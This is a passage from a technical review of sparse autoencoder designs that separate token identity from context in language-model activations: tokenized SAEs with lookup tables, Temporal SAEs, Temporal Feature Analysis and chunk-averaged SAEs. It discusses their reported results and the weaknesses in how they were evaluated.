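Dooms and Wilhelm suggest limiting the table to the most common tokens if memory is short. They expect half of the vocabulary to be enough but haven't tested it. For their GPT-2 SAEs, this would reduce the total size from three times that of an ordinary SAE to twice. If token frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly, the most common half of the vocabulary would cover 94% of positions, and the top 1,000 tokens would cover about 66%.

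If the table is truncated, the dictionary has to reconstruct the omitted tokens by itself. Ordinary SAEs already reconstruct these tokens worst, and some features for rare word pieces, such as "Tor" and "cran", would probably return.

The table could also merge tokens that differ only in capitals or spaces. Trained rows for such tokens are similar, with a median similarity of 0.89 between a row and its closest neighbour. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) merge tokens this way for tables inside a language model, reducing a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23%. With merged tokens, an SAE's dictionary would have to represent the difference between " the" and "The", which carries information about where sentences begin.

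The regression that Poduval and colleagues use could shrink the table much further. If the earlier layer is the token embedding $e_v$, the prediction $A e_v + c$ depends only on the token, so it is a lookup table whose rows are all computed with the same matrix. For GPT-2 small, it would need about 590,000 numbers instead of 38.6 million. The rows would be less accurate, because the feed-forward blocks transform embeddings nonlinearly.

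### Tables for longer phrases

The same approach could cover n-grams as well as single tokens. A complete table of bigrams would be far too large, with 2.5 billion rows of 768 numbers taking up almost 8 terabytes. A table for the 92,000 most common bigrams would need about 71 million numbers, less than twice as many as the table for single tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm see extending the table to n-grams as mainly an engineering problem. The training buffer would have to store the last few tokens with each activation, and the SAE would need a rule for phrases missing from the table, such as using the row for the last token alone.

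Cheng and colleagues have solved much of the engineering for language models, where such tables help with prediction. They assign each n-gram to a row with a hash function, so different n-grams can share a row. Several hash functions, each with its own table, make it unlikely that two n-grams share all their rows. The rows needed depend only on the text, so the system can fetch them in advance. It can keep common n-grams in fast memory and rare ones in slower storage. Keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in the computer's main memory slowed the system by less than 3%.

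Hashing would make the rows of a tokenized SAE harder to interpret, because each row would mix unrelated phrases instead of belonging to one known token. Cheng and colleagues also multiply the retrieved vector by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that is low when the vector conflicts with the current activation. A gate would let the vector for the token "Gate" be stronger after "Golden", which a fixed row can't do. But the table's contribution would then depend on context, which the design was meant to keep out of the table.

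Designers must also decide which multi-token sequences to include in the table. Many words take up several tokens, and a row for such a word serves the same purpose as a row for a single-token word like "told". But a row for a phrase like "Golden Gate" or "was told" replaces a context feature. Researchers who find phrase features uninteresting would welcome this, but those who want to study how the model recognises a name would lose the feature they were looking for.

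### Features from an earlier layer

Another commenter proposed replacing tokens with the features of an SAE from an earlier layer. Whenever an earlier feature fires, the later SAE would add a vector for it:

$$\hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\, z_t + b_{\text{dec}} + U\, z_t^{\text{early}}$$

Here $z_t^{\text{early}}$ contains the earlier SAE's feature strengths at the same position, and each column of $U$ represents one of those features as it appears at the later layer. The token table is the special case in which $z_t^{\text{early}}$ has one entry per vocabulary item, with a 1 for the current token and zeros elsewhere.

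Dooms and Wilhelm liked the idea and suggested starting with a very sparse SAE at layer 1 or 2. By those layers, attention has begun to combine the pieces of words and common phrases, so the SAE's features might correspond to words rather than the tokenizer's fragments. This would achieve much of what an n-gram table does without needing a list of phrases. Unlike a table, this SAE needs an encoder, but all the later SAEs could share it.

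They also describe a version that repeats this at every layer. Each SAE would add its new features to a common pool, and later layers would copy the decoder vectors and adjust them. A researcher could then follow one feature through the model instead of matching similar features between separate dictionaries. But the pool would grow with every layer, and so would the number of active features used in each reconstruction. Active features also accumulate in Poduval and colleagues' design, where the reconstruction at the fourth layer uses those of all four SAEs. A fair comparison with an ordinary SAE would have to count all the active features used.

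## What the added table gains and what it costs

On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a tokenized SAE uses about 25% fewer active features than an ordinary SAE to reconstruct activations equally well. Dooms and Wilhelm trained ReLU, gated and TopK SAEs, and ReLU and TopK versions with a lookup table. (A gated SAE computes separately whether a feature fires and how strongly.) Each had 12,288 features and trained on about 300 million tokens, by which point the scores had almost stopped improving. They compared the curves of reconstruction error and added cross-entropy against $L_0$.

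The 25% figure doesn't count the table's row, which also contributes to every reconstruction. If an ordinary SAE needs 40 active features, the tokenized one needs 30 plus a row, a reduction of 9 vectors, or 22.5%. With only 8 active features in the ordinary SAE, the tokenized one needs 6 plus a row, and the reduction falls to 12.5%. Dooms and Wilhelm report that tokenized SAEs still reconstruct well with very few active features, where counting the row makes the most difference, but they don't give a separate figure for that range.

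By mistake, the table in the ReLU version stayed at its starting values throughout training. The preprint mentions this only for the ReLU version, but Dooms or Wilhelm commented on their forum post that the uploaded folder for this comparison contains tables fixed at twice the unigram activations. It is therefore unclear whether the table behind the 25% figure was trained. If it wasn't, the figure probably understates the gain, because a row at twice the unigram activation adds too much of the token's vector, and something else has to cancel the excess.

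This doubt doesn't apply to a comparison across layers 5 to 11, because those tables were trained, according to the same comment. Dooms and Wilhelm compared TopK SAEs with and without a table, using 30 active features and about 250 million training tokens. The table improved reconstruction at every layer, and the improvement didn't visibly shrink with depth.

### Reaching the same quality sooner

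The tokenized SAE paper presents training speed as the design's main advantage. It measures how soon each tokenized SAE reaches the final score of its ordinary TopK counterpart. On GPT-2 small, this took between a sixth and a tenth of the training, or roughly 25 to 42 million tokens instead of 250 million, which takes minutes on a consumer graphics card. The table makes each training step 3% to 5% slower, but using fewer tokens also saves time running GPT-2 to collect activations.

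The eightfold reduction in training time is closely related to the 25% reduction in active features, although it looks like a much larger gain. An SAE's error falls quickly at first and then very slowly, so a slightly lower error can correspond to a large saving in training time. For example, if the error falls by 0.01 each time the amount of training doubles, lowering it by 0.03 takes three doublings, or eight times as much training.

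This may also help explain why the speed-up reported in the forum post grows with depth, even though the current token should matter less in later layers. If the ordinary SAE's error falls more slowly in those layers, the same lead in quality saves more time.

The speed-up also depends on how well the ordinary SAEs were trained. Dooms and Wilhelm used a learning rate of 0.0001 for all encoders and decoders and didn't fine-tune their settings. A higher rate might have let the ordinary SAEs catch up somewhat. Either way, the speed-up is useful for someone who needs SAEs for every layer of a small model by the end of the day.

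### Pythia 1.4B

Dooms and Wilhelm trained tokenized SAEs on only one larger model, the 24-layer Pythia 1.4B. These were TopK SAEs with about 16,000 features, 50 active at a time, trained on only 70 million tokens because of limited computing power. The table shows added cross-entropy, with the last two columns calculated from their figures.

| Layer | Ordinary TopK | Tokenized TopK | Reduction | Relative reduction |
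|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 0.031 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 0.026 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 0.034 | 22% |

The relative gain falls by almost half between layers 12 and 20, mainly because the ordinary SAE does twice as much damage at layer 20. The table repairs about the same amount of damage at both layers, so it seems to stay useful late in the model. The drop in relative gain is what we would expect if later activations depend more on context, which the table can't supply.

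Three layers aren't enough to establish a trend, and short training makes these figures harder to interpret. If a table speeds up training as much on Pythia as on GPT-2, the tokenized SAEs were much closer to their final quality after 70 million tokens than the ordinary ones, so part of the gap would come from faster training. The gap probably wouldn't disappear with full training, because Dooms and Wilhelm saw no sign of the ordinary SAEs catching up, and the gap on GPT-2 remained after 250 million tokens. But its size, and how fast it shrinks with depth, could change.

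### Features that fire on a single token

The table was also supposed to change what the dictionary learns. Dooms and Wilhelm repeated their single-token test on the tokenized SAEs for layer 8 and found that fewer than 5% of features in each fired on any single token. The figure for Joseph Bloom's ordinary SAE at the same layer is 76%, but the two are not directly comparable because Bloom's dictionary is twice as wide and the tests may use different thresholds. The 76% has no stated minimum activation strength, while the later test seems to count only strong activations. A fair comparison would apply the same threshold to the ordinary SAEs that Dooms and Wilhelm trained.

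Encoder vectors in the tokenized TopK SAE matched individual tokens much less closely than those in an otherwise identical TopK SAE without a table. The measure was the highest cosine similarity between each feature's encoder vector and any token's unigram activation. The result supports the claim that the table represents token information that features would otherwise represent.

The effect may be weaker in wide dictionaries. In the forum post, Dooms and Wilhelm write that small tokenized SAEs rarely represent individual tokens, but that simple features are "perhaps overly prevalent" in large ones. A bug left the tables untrained in their experiments with different widths, which may explain why large SAEs had so many simple features. But even a trained table may leave enough of a very common token's vector unexplained for the SAE to learn a feature for that token, especially if the dictionary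 is wide.

A drop in token features is only useful if better features replace them. To test this, Dooms and Wilhelm applied their lengthening check, which counts how many tokens from the end of a feature's strongest example are needed to make it fire. Compared with the ordinary TopK SAE, the tokenized one had a smaller share of features that fired on the last token alone and a larger share at nearly every length from three tokens up. Features in layer 5 generally needed fewer tokens than features in layer 10.

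A feature that needs more text to activate doesn't necessarily represent something more complex. Dooms and Wilhelm point out that a feature may respond to its position in the text, so it could fail to activate on a short ending even if the missing words are irrelevant to it.

Their labels for the first 25 features of the tokenized TopK SAE at layer 8 give a better idea of what the dictionary contains:

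| Kind of feature | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall topic | 1 | Movie storylines |
| Part of a word | 4 | The second token of a word |
| Short phrase or group of words | 7 | "shown that", "found that" |
| Word near punctuation | 3 | "If" after punctuation |
| Phrase with a gap | 2 | "to", any token, "and" |
| Repetition or sequence | 2 | A token that appeared earlier in the text |
| Only weak activations | 4 | |
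| Unknown | 2 | |

None of the 25 features has a label as plain as "told" or "Pier", whereas 13 of the first 21 labels in Bloom's dictionary named a token or a set of tokens. But only one of the 25 is about the topic of a passage, and fourteen depend on word pieces, short phrases or nearby punctuation. Most of the dictionary entries that the table freed therefore seem to represent slightly longer local patterns. This is as expected from the imbalance argument, since short phrases are the next most common pattern in the data.

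The dictionary does contain features for broader ideas. Among those Dooms and Wilhelm selected as interesting, one fires on health hazards, such as "injury", "fumes" and "erosion", and another on the full names of famous people, particularly politicians. A third fires on "board", "Commission" and "Council", and looks much like a token-identity feature for a set of tokens. Because they chose these examples by hand, the examples show what a tokenized SAE can learn but give little evidence of how often it does so.

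They also expect the table to make feature splitting less confusing. An ordinary SAE may learn a feature for "the" in mathematical text, whereas a tokenized one could keep "the" in the table and use a general feature for mathematical text. They haven't tested this. It would work if mathematical context changes the activation of "the" in the same way it changes the activations of other words. If the change is specific to "the", the dictionary would still need a separate feature for it.

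### Dead features

In layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs had from about as many dead features as ordinary TopK SAEs to twice as many, depending on the layer. The share of the dictionary that was dead was highest at layer 5, at 50%, and lowest at layer 10, at 10%.

These features are easy to find because each encoder vector starts out parallel to its decoder vector. Training usually changes the angle between them, but a feature that is never among the $k$ strongest receives no updates, so both vectors keep their original directions. Dooms and Wilhelm found a cluster of features whose encoder and decoder vectors still had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. These were almost exactly the features whose strength never rose above 3. Nearly all had a similarity below 0.2 to every feature in Bloom's dictionary, and many were hard to interpret.

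Dead features make the 5% figure look slightly better than it is, because a feature that never fires can't fire on a single token either. If 5% of the whole dictionary responds to single tokens and a share $\delta$ of it is dead, the share among living features is

$$\frac{0.05}{1 - \delta}$$

This is 5.6% if a tenth of the dictionary is dead and 10% if half of it is. The true share for layer 8 is probably closer to the lower figure, because only four of the first 25 features had nothing but weak activations. Dead features therefore can't explain the low number of token features. They could matter more for the encoder comparison, because every unused feature with a nearly random direction lowers the typical similarity to token vectors.

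They also weaken the evidence that features with longer context took the freed places. The lengthening check left out features that never fired strongly, so its percentages seem to cover only the rest. At layer 5, half of the tokenized dictionary may be dead, compared with perhaps a quarter of the ordinary one. The tokenized SAE would then need 1.5 times as high a percentage of long-context features to have the same number of them. Percentages alone therefore can't establish Dooms and Wilhelm's conclusion that the lost token features "translated into additional features requiring longer context". Counts of living features at each context length would show whether it holds.

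The cause of the extra dead features is unknown. The table may explain so much of an early-layer activation that fewer features are needed, which would fit the decrease from layer 5 to layer 10. If so, some of the features that the table was supposed to free for context are going unused. Dooms and Wilhelm used none of the usual countermeasures. They suggest adding Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss, which gives dead features a training signal, and expect it to improve training time and reconstruction. The loss would probably help an ordinary SAE too.

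### Scoring 20 features by hand

Dooms and Wilhelm also graded 20 features from each of five SAEs for layer 8, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. They used a rubric by two Anthropic researchers, Cunningham and Conerly, for scoring complexity from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep semantics) and consistency from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (a pattern without exceptions).

| SAE | Table | Consistency | Complexity |
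|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's public SAE | No | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| ReLU | No | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| ReLU | Yes | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| TopK | No | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| TopK | Yes | 4.2 | 3.0 |

With a table, the complexity score rose by 1.8 for ReLU autoencoders and 1.3 for TopK autoencoders. The consistency score fell slightly for ReLU and rose for TopK. Dooms and Wilhelm call these scores preliminary and advise caution because the samples are small.

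The paper doesn't report how much the scores varied within each SAE. If the standard deviation was 1.2, the standard error of a difference between two averages of 20 scores would be about 0.38. The increases in complexity would then be too large to attribute to chance, while the increase in consistency for TopK would be borderline. The tokenized TopK SAE's lead of 0.5 in complexity over Bloom's SAE could easily be due to chance.

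Bloom's SAE has no table either, but its complexity is 1.4 higher than that of the ordinary ReLU SAE that Dooms and Wilhelm trained, where almost every feature must have scored 1. Changes in width, data or training can therefore raise complexity nearly as much as a table does. The scores are good evidence that a table helps under Dooms and Wilhelm's training settings, but much weaker evidence that an SAE with a table beats a well-trained ordinary one.

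The ReLU SAE with a table had almost as high a complexity as the tokenized TopK SAE. If it is the same ReLU SAE as in the reconstruction comparison, its table never learned anything, so a fixed set of token vectors might be enough to discourage most token features. Training the table would then mainly improve reconstruction.

### The objection about size

A tokenized SAE for GPT-2 has 50,257 more vectors than the ordinary SAE it is compared with. Wider SAEs usually reconstruct better, so the gain could come from the extra vectors alone, whether or not they are tied to tokens. Logan Riggs raised this in the comments on the forum post and asked for a comparison at different dictionary sizes.

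In *All of tdooms's Comments + Replies*, Dooms, who posts as tdooms, answered that a tokenized SAE with an expansion factor of 8 beats an ordinary one with a factor of 64, with 30 active features in each. He cautioned that the bug mentioned above had left the tables in the main set of runs at their starting values, so he plotted a working version separately. He also cautioned that he had trained on only 130 million tokens and that the wide SAE was improving slightly faster towards the end.

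Riggs then proposed a stricter test comparing an ordinary SAE with a tokenized SAE, both trained on 300 million tokens. The ordinary SAE would have about 56,000 features, with 30 active. The tokenized SAE would have an expansion factor of 8 and 29 active features, and the row from the table would count as the thirtieth. He gave the ordinary SAE's expansion factor as 80, but 56,000 features correspond to a factor of about 73.

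The existing comparison is closer to this test than it may seem:

| | Tokenized, factor 8 | Ordinary, factor 64 | Ordinary, size-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and table rows | 56,401 | 49,152 | 56,401 |
| Encoder vectors | 6,144 | 49,152 | 56,401 |
| Weights, without biases | 48 million | 75 million | 87 million |
| Vectors used per position | 31 | 30 | 30 |

The tokenized SAE has 15% more entries than the SAE it is compared with but 36% fewer weights, because the rows of its lookup table need no encoder vectors. It also uses one more vector at each position. Having 15% more entries is unlikely to explain the result, so the objection that any 50,000 extra vectors would do the same looks weak, at least after short training.

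Training time is the more serious problem. With 30 of 49,152 features active per token, the average feature in the wide SAE gets an eighth as many updates as one in a dictionary of 6,144. Wider SAEs also had more dead features in these experiments, and Riggs noted that a fair test might need the auxiliary loss to keep similar numbers of features alive. After 130 million tokens, the ordinary SAE may have been undertrained, with fewer live features than its nominal size suggests.

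Riggs also wrote that better performance from the tokenized SAE would be a solid argument for using it. Equal performance would still favour it, because it trains faster, 50,000 of its entries need no interpretation, and it has to compute only a ninth as many feature strengths at each position. Worse performance would mean that forcing one vector per token is a bad constraint compared with letting training determine which tokens share features.

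Dooms called the proposal completely fair and said he would look into it. Neither the preprint nor Dooms and Wilhelm's project page includes a result, and no one else seems to have published one.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary SAE of almost the right size in *VASAE*. Their SAEs had 50,257 features, 32 of them active, and were trained on the layers of GPT-2 small. To test whether pulling decoder vectors towards token embeddings would harm reconstruction, they compared their method with the ordinary SAE and with a dictionary made entirely of fixed token embeddings. The fixed embeddings reconstructed activations less well, which suggests that token vectors can't replace a learned dictionary. But the comparison didn't include an SAE with a separate lookup table, so it doesn't settle Riggs's question.

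### The table as a token detector

The table might be worth having even if a matched comparison went badly. Its trained rows identify the current token in running text much better than unigram activations do, with 98% against 77% at layer 5 and 88% against 35% at layer 10. A difference this large is possible despite their median cosine similarity of 0.91, because at that similarity the component of a row perpendicular to its unigram activation is still 41% as long as the row.

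The result matters because it shows that the rows point in directions specific to their tokens, not because anyone needs a detector for a token that is already visible in the text. That specificity could help in circuit analysis, where researchers trace which parts of a model pass information to which others. Riggs pointed out that if a later feature reads from a row's direction, we know that it is using information about the current token. Dooms said he was partly motivated by disappointing circuits in which the important features merely name a token.

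Riggs cautioned that if the rows for all number tokens pointed in the same direction, a later feature that seemed to read from the row for "9" would be reading from a general direction for numbers. Rows for closely related tokens are quite similar, so researchers would have to check a row's neighbours before naming the information after one token.

High accuracy also doesn't prove that the table has separated the token from the context. The activations contain the token's identity whether or not the dictionary also represents it. A direct test would be to train a classifier to identify the current token from the feature strengths $z$ alone. If the classifier were much less accurate with a tokenized SAE than with an ordinary one, the table would have removed that information from the dictionary. The encoder comparison suggests the classifier would be less accurate, but features for groups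 of words could still identify the token when several fire together.

### What remains untested

Dooms and Wilhelm's evidence consists of reconstruction scores, tests of how features respond to short inputs, and their own grading. Later work on designs for context features hasn't added to this evidence. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, compared their Temporal SAE with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, but not with a tokenized SAE. There seems to be no published replication on a model newer than Pythia 1.4B, and no independent benchmark result.

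Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark would be an obvious first test for designs with a lookup table. It covers seven designs, none with a table, and seven of its eight tests measure something other than reconstruction. Differences in reconstruction between most of these designs became much smaller between 100 and 500 active features, so the table's advantage at 30 might not carry over to SAEs with more active features.

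For several of the tests, experimenters would have to decide what to do with the table. One test checks whether editing features can make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city. The experimenter replaces some feature strengths at "Paris" with those from "Tokyo" and decodes the result. In a tokenized SAE, the decoder would still add the row for "Paris". Replacing that row with the one for "Tokyo" would bring in everything the "Tokyo" row contains, including any information about language.

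A drawback of the design is that whatever the model works out from a token alone, such as the country a city is in, can end up in that token's row. An ordinary SAE might represent Paris with separate features for capital cities and for France, but the table stores a single vector with no such breakdown. This could hide part of the process from a researcher studying how a model recalls facts about a name.

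The test for feature absorption would have a related problem. Absorption happens when a general feature, such as one for words starting with S, doesn't activate on certain words because a more specific feature covers them. The token determines its first letter, so each row of the table can include the direction for its own letter, and the dictionary may have no letter feature at all. The test might then find severe absorption even though the reconstruction has lost nothing.

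Tests that remove a concept by deleting features have the opposite problem. One uses a classifier that should recognise professions but has also learned to rely on gender, and measures whether deleting a few features removes that reliance. The classifier's input is the SAE's output, where the lookup-table rows for "she" and "his" would still carry gender after the features were deleted. A tokenized SAE could therefore do badly on this test unless the experimenter also edited those rows.

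Good results on these tests would still need a control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested trained SAEs against versions whose encoder or decoder vectors stayed at or near their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on finding labelled concepts with a few features, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing facts.

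They also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features that varied greatly in frequency. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A better reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a tokenized SAE has found better context features. Training a tokenized SAE with a normal table but random, fixed decoder vectors would show how much of its performance comes from the table alone.

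GPT-2 small is a poor model for such tests. Karvonen and colleagues found that several of them gave quite different results on Pythia 160M than on Gemma 2 2B. They attribute this to the smaller model handling the concepts involved less well. The table would need about 256,000 rows on Gemma, but the experiment would still be feasible. Many of the benchmark's scores were close to their final values after 50 million training tokens, and its designers required the full set of tests to finish within one to two hours per SAE.

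## Other ways to separate the token from its context

A lookup table separates out token information by vocabulary item. In the design by Dooms and Wilhelm, the decoder adds the same vector at every occurrence of a given token, such as "told", and the dictionary reconstructs the rest. Several other designs don't use the token's identity. They rely on the fact that the current token usually changes from one position to the next, while the topic of a passage stays the same for many positions.

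The two criteria classify short phrases differently. A feature for "Golden Gate" depends on context, so a tokenized SAE keeps it in the dictionary alongside features for topics. But it fires at only one position, so a design based on timing groups it with "told". The first arrangement would suit someone studying how a model recognises names, though someone searching a dictionary for medical advice might prefer the second.

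### Temporal SAEs

Bhalla and colleagues assume that an activation combines high-level information, which hardly changes within a text, with low-level information about the particular token. Their Temporal SAE reserves 20% of its features, about 3,300 of 16,000, for the high-level part. The reconstruction loss has two terms:

$$\lVert x_t - W_H\, z_t^H - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert x_t - W_{\text{dec}}\, z_t - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert_2^2$$

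Here $z_t^H$ contains the strengths of the high-level features, and $W_H$ contains their decoder vectors. In the first term, the high-level features must reconstruct the activation by themselves. In the second, the whole dictionary reconstructs it, and the low-level features add what the high-level features left out. Matryoshka SAEs use the same nested arrangement.

What is new is a contrastive loss on the high-level features. A training batch contains $N$ pairs of neighbouring positions, shuffled so that different pairs mostly come from different texts. For pair $i$, let $c_i$ be the high-level strengths at the current position and $c_i'$ those at the position before it. With $s$ for cosine similarity, the loss is

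$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{e^{s(c_i,\, c_i')}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(c_i,\, c_j')}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{e^{s(c_i,\, c_i')}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(c_j,\, c_i')}}$$

The numerator of the first fraction is larger when the high-level features at neighbouring positions are more similar. The denominator compares the current position with the preceding position of every pair in the batch, so the fraction is large only if a position resembles its own neighbour more than it resembles the preceding positions in other pairs. The second fraction makes the same comparison in the other direction, from each preceding position to all the current ones.

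Suppose the batch has two pairs from texts on different topics, and no token occurs twice. The table gives the value of the first half of the loss for three kinds of high-level features.

| High-level features | Similarity to own neighbour | Similarity to the other text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the topic | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Identify only the token | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Are the same everywhere | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

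Features that identify only the token do as badly as constant features, which never change. Bhalla and colleagues needed the denominator to discourage constant features, because a simple penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens would discourage only the token features.

### What the probes found

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 20 features active on average. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict three labels from the features at each token of exam questions. The semantic label was the question's subject, such as professional medicine. The contextual label was which question the token came from, and the syntactic label was the token's part of speech. Some probes could use only 1, 5, 10 or 20 features, while others could use the whole dictionary.

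The Temporal SAE did clearly better than the Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on the semantic and contextual labels, with little or no loss on part of speech. The same pattern appeared on Wikipedia and web text and in the smaller Pythia 160M. Its reconstruction was barely worse. On Gemma, it explained 75% of the variance, the same as Matryoshka, while BatchTopK explained 76%.

The contextual result is the least surprising, because the contrastive loss trains the high-level features to tell texts apart. The result on subject labels is better evidence, since training never used those labels and the loss treats two questions on the same subject as different texts.

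Bhalla and colleagues also tested variants of the design on Pythia and measured the accuracy of probes that use five features. The table shows the change in accuracy from the standard Temporal SAE.

| Change to the design | Semantic | Contextual | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise change between neighbours, without comparing texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Pair each token with a random earlier one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
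| Reserve 50% of features for the high level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Reserve 10% of features for the high level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The first row supports the choice of a contrastive loss over a simple smoothness penalty. The next two show a trade-off, since performance improves on context but drops by about as much on part of speech.

### Where the Temporal SAE puts the token

Probes found about as much syntactic information in the high-level features as in the low-level ones. We would expect more of the token information in the low-level features, since the design leaves them free to represent tokens. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the result to the nested training. The first term of the loss requires the high-level features to reconstruct the whole activation, and a reconstruction that leaves out the token is poor. That term therefore rewards them for representing the token,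 while the contrastive loss discourages it.

Part of speech is also only a rough stand-in for token identity. Training a classifier to recover the exact token from each group would show how well the design separates token identity from context.

A Temporal SAE still learns some token features. Bhalla and colleagues used one to compare preferred and rejected answers in a dataset that Anthropic collected for safety training. Among the 15 features that differed most, the eleventh has the description "the word the". Others concerned crime, violence and etiquette, and several seemed to reflect the greater length of the rejected answers. The Matryoshka SAE's list looked less relevant, with features for bicycle components and data management.

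The high-level features were also better for steering, in which researchers turn up a feature while the model writes. Across 30 features, they gave a better balance between introducing the intended concept and keeping the text coherent. Turning the Matryoshka features up high often made the model repeat tokens.

Later work has had mixed results in separating the token from its context. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, retrained the Temporal SAE on the same two models and measured the largest jumps in feature strength between neighbouring tokens, where a lower score means a smoother feature.

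| Model | Measured by | High-level features | Low-level features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia 160M | Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Luo and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The Gemma scores agree, but the order is reversed on Pythia, perhaps because of differences in training. Even so, reserving a group of features for slow information doesn't guarantee that the group will hold it.

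### Predicting an activation from earlier text

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that the sparsity penalty in ordinary SAEs is a sum over positions, which is equivalent to assuming that the features at one position are independent of those at the next. Real activations are strongly related to those before them. Lubana and colleagues could account for up to 80% of an activation's variance by reconstructing it as a combination of the preceding 500 activations.

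Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a predictable part and a new part:

$$z_t^{\text{pred}} = \mathrm{Attention}\left(x_t;\; x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}\right)$$

$$z_t^{\text{new}} = \sigma\left( D^{\top}\big(x_t - D\, z_t^{\text{pred}}\big) \right)$$

$$\hat{x}_t = D\left( z_t^{\text{pred}} + z_t^{\text{new}} \right)$$

An attention layer first predicts part of each activation from earlier activations. An ordinary sparse encoder, with TopK or BatchTopK as $\sigma$, then encodes the remainder. Both parts use the same dictionary $D$, but only the remainder's code has to be sparse, so the predicted part can use any number of features.

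On Gemma 2 2B, the method and a BatchTopK SAE each explained 79% of the variance on web text. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but alone explained only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the new part. This may be because the equations have no decoder bias. If all activations share a large vector, the predictable part has to supply it, which would add to its length without explaining any variance.

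To find out what each part represents, Lubana and colleagues split the activations in a passage into slowly and quickly changing components. They then compared the pattern of similarities between tokens in each set of features with the pattern in each component, using a measure that equals 1 when the two patterns are the same.

| Features | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
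|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |

In stories, the predictable part grouped tokens by event. The new part, like ordinary SAEs, mostly grouped them by word, so occurrences of "and" ended up together. Token identity therefore seems to be mainly in the new part, which is the only sparse one.

Temporal Feature Analysis does nearly the reverse of a tokenized SAE, which uses a lookup table to remove the token and leaves the sparse dictionary to represent context. Temporal Feature Analysis removes much of the context instead, so its sparse features follow the fast component even more closely than an ordinary SAE's do. They aren't all token features, and Lubana and colleagues' examples include features for optimism and manipulation. But the part that represents slowly changing context isn't constrained to be sparse, so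 it doesn't give researchers a list of sparse features for that context.

The separation may also be incomplete, because the attention layer uses the current activation to decide which earlier ones to draw on. In a passage of 500 tokens, "the" may have occurred 25 times. Attention could copy the vector for "the" from one of those occurrences, so a common token would count as predictable even though nothing before it made that word likely. In the examples that Lubana and colleagues plot, attention follows blocks of text that correspond to parts of a story, which suggests that such copying isn't its main role. Measuring how often attention selects an earlier occurrence of the same token would settle this.

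Phrase features could also become harder to detect. In the proposed variant that subtracts the token's row first, the encoder could lose the evidence for "Gate" in "Golden Gate". In Temporal Feature Analysis, it could lose the evidence for "Golden". The standard tokenized SAE avoids this problem because its encoder reads the full activation.

The predictable part is also useful for other purposes. Garden-path sentences lead readers to a wrong reading at first. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" looks like a noun but is a verb. The predictable part linked words in such sentences according to the correct reading, while the ordinary SAEs followed the misleading one. In chat transcripts, it also separated the user's words from the assistant's, although Lubana and colleagues had trained it on a model without chat training.

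The method worked best near the middle of the model. At layer 26 of a Llama model, about four fifths of the way through, the new part accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard contextual information that the next prediction doesn't need, and that ordinary SAEs may suit those layers better. The method also adds a large attention layer, which Luo and colleagues put at about a billion parameters for a dictionary of 16,384 features. A full lookup table for Gemma 2 2B, with about 256,000 rows of 2,304 numbers, would need about 590 million parameters.

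### Averaging over a span

Another way to weaken the token is to average activations over a span of tokens before passing them to the SAE. Suppose a word's vector has length 2 and the word occurs once in a span of 128 tokens. It contributes 2/128, or about 0.016, to the average. If a topic's vector has length 3 and is present at half the positions, it contributes 1.5. Averaging raises the ratio of the topic's length to the word's from 1.5 to almost 100.

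*Beyond Token Scale*, published in September 2026, describes three SAEs that read such averages. It calls the spans chunks, and the SAEs differ in what they have to reconstruct:

- Mean-Chunk rebuilds the average that it reads.
- Cross-Chunk predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk in the same document.
- Joint-Chunk does both, using half of its dictionary for the prediction.

The language model processes the two chunks separately, so attention can't carry information from one to the other. This matters most for Cross-Chunk. The subject that the chunks share helps predict one from the other, while a word that occurs in only one of them helps little. A name that recurs throughout a document would still be useful, so Cross-Chunk discourages features for words confined to one chunk more than it discourages word features in general.

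All the SAEs were trained on activations from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using a billion tokens of text. In samples of 1,000 features each, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features passed the test for a shared concept, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK. The difference is too large to be due to chance.

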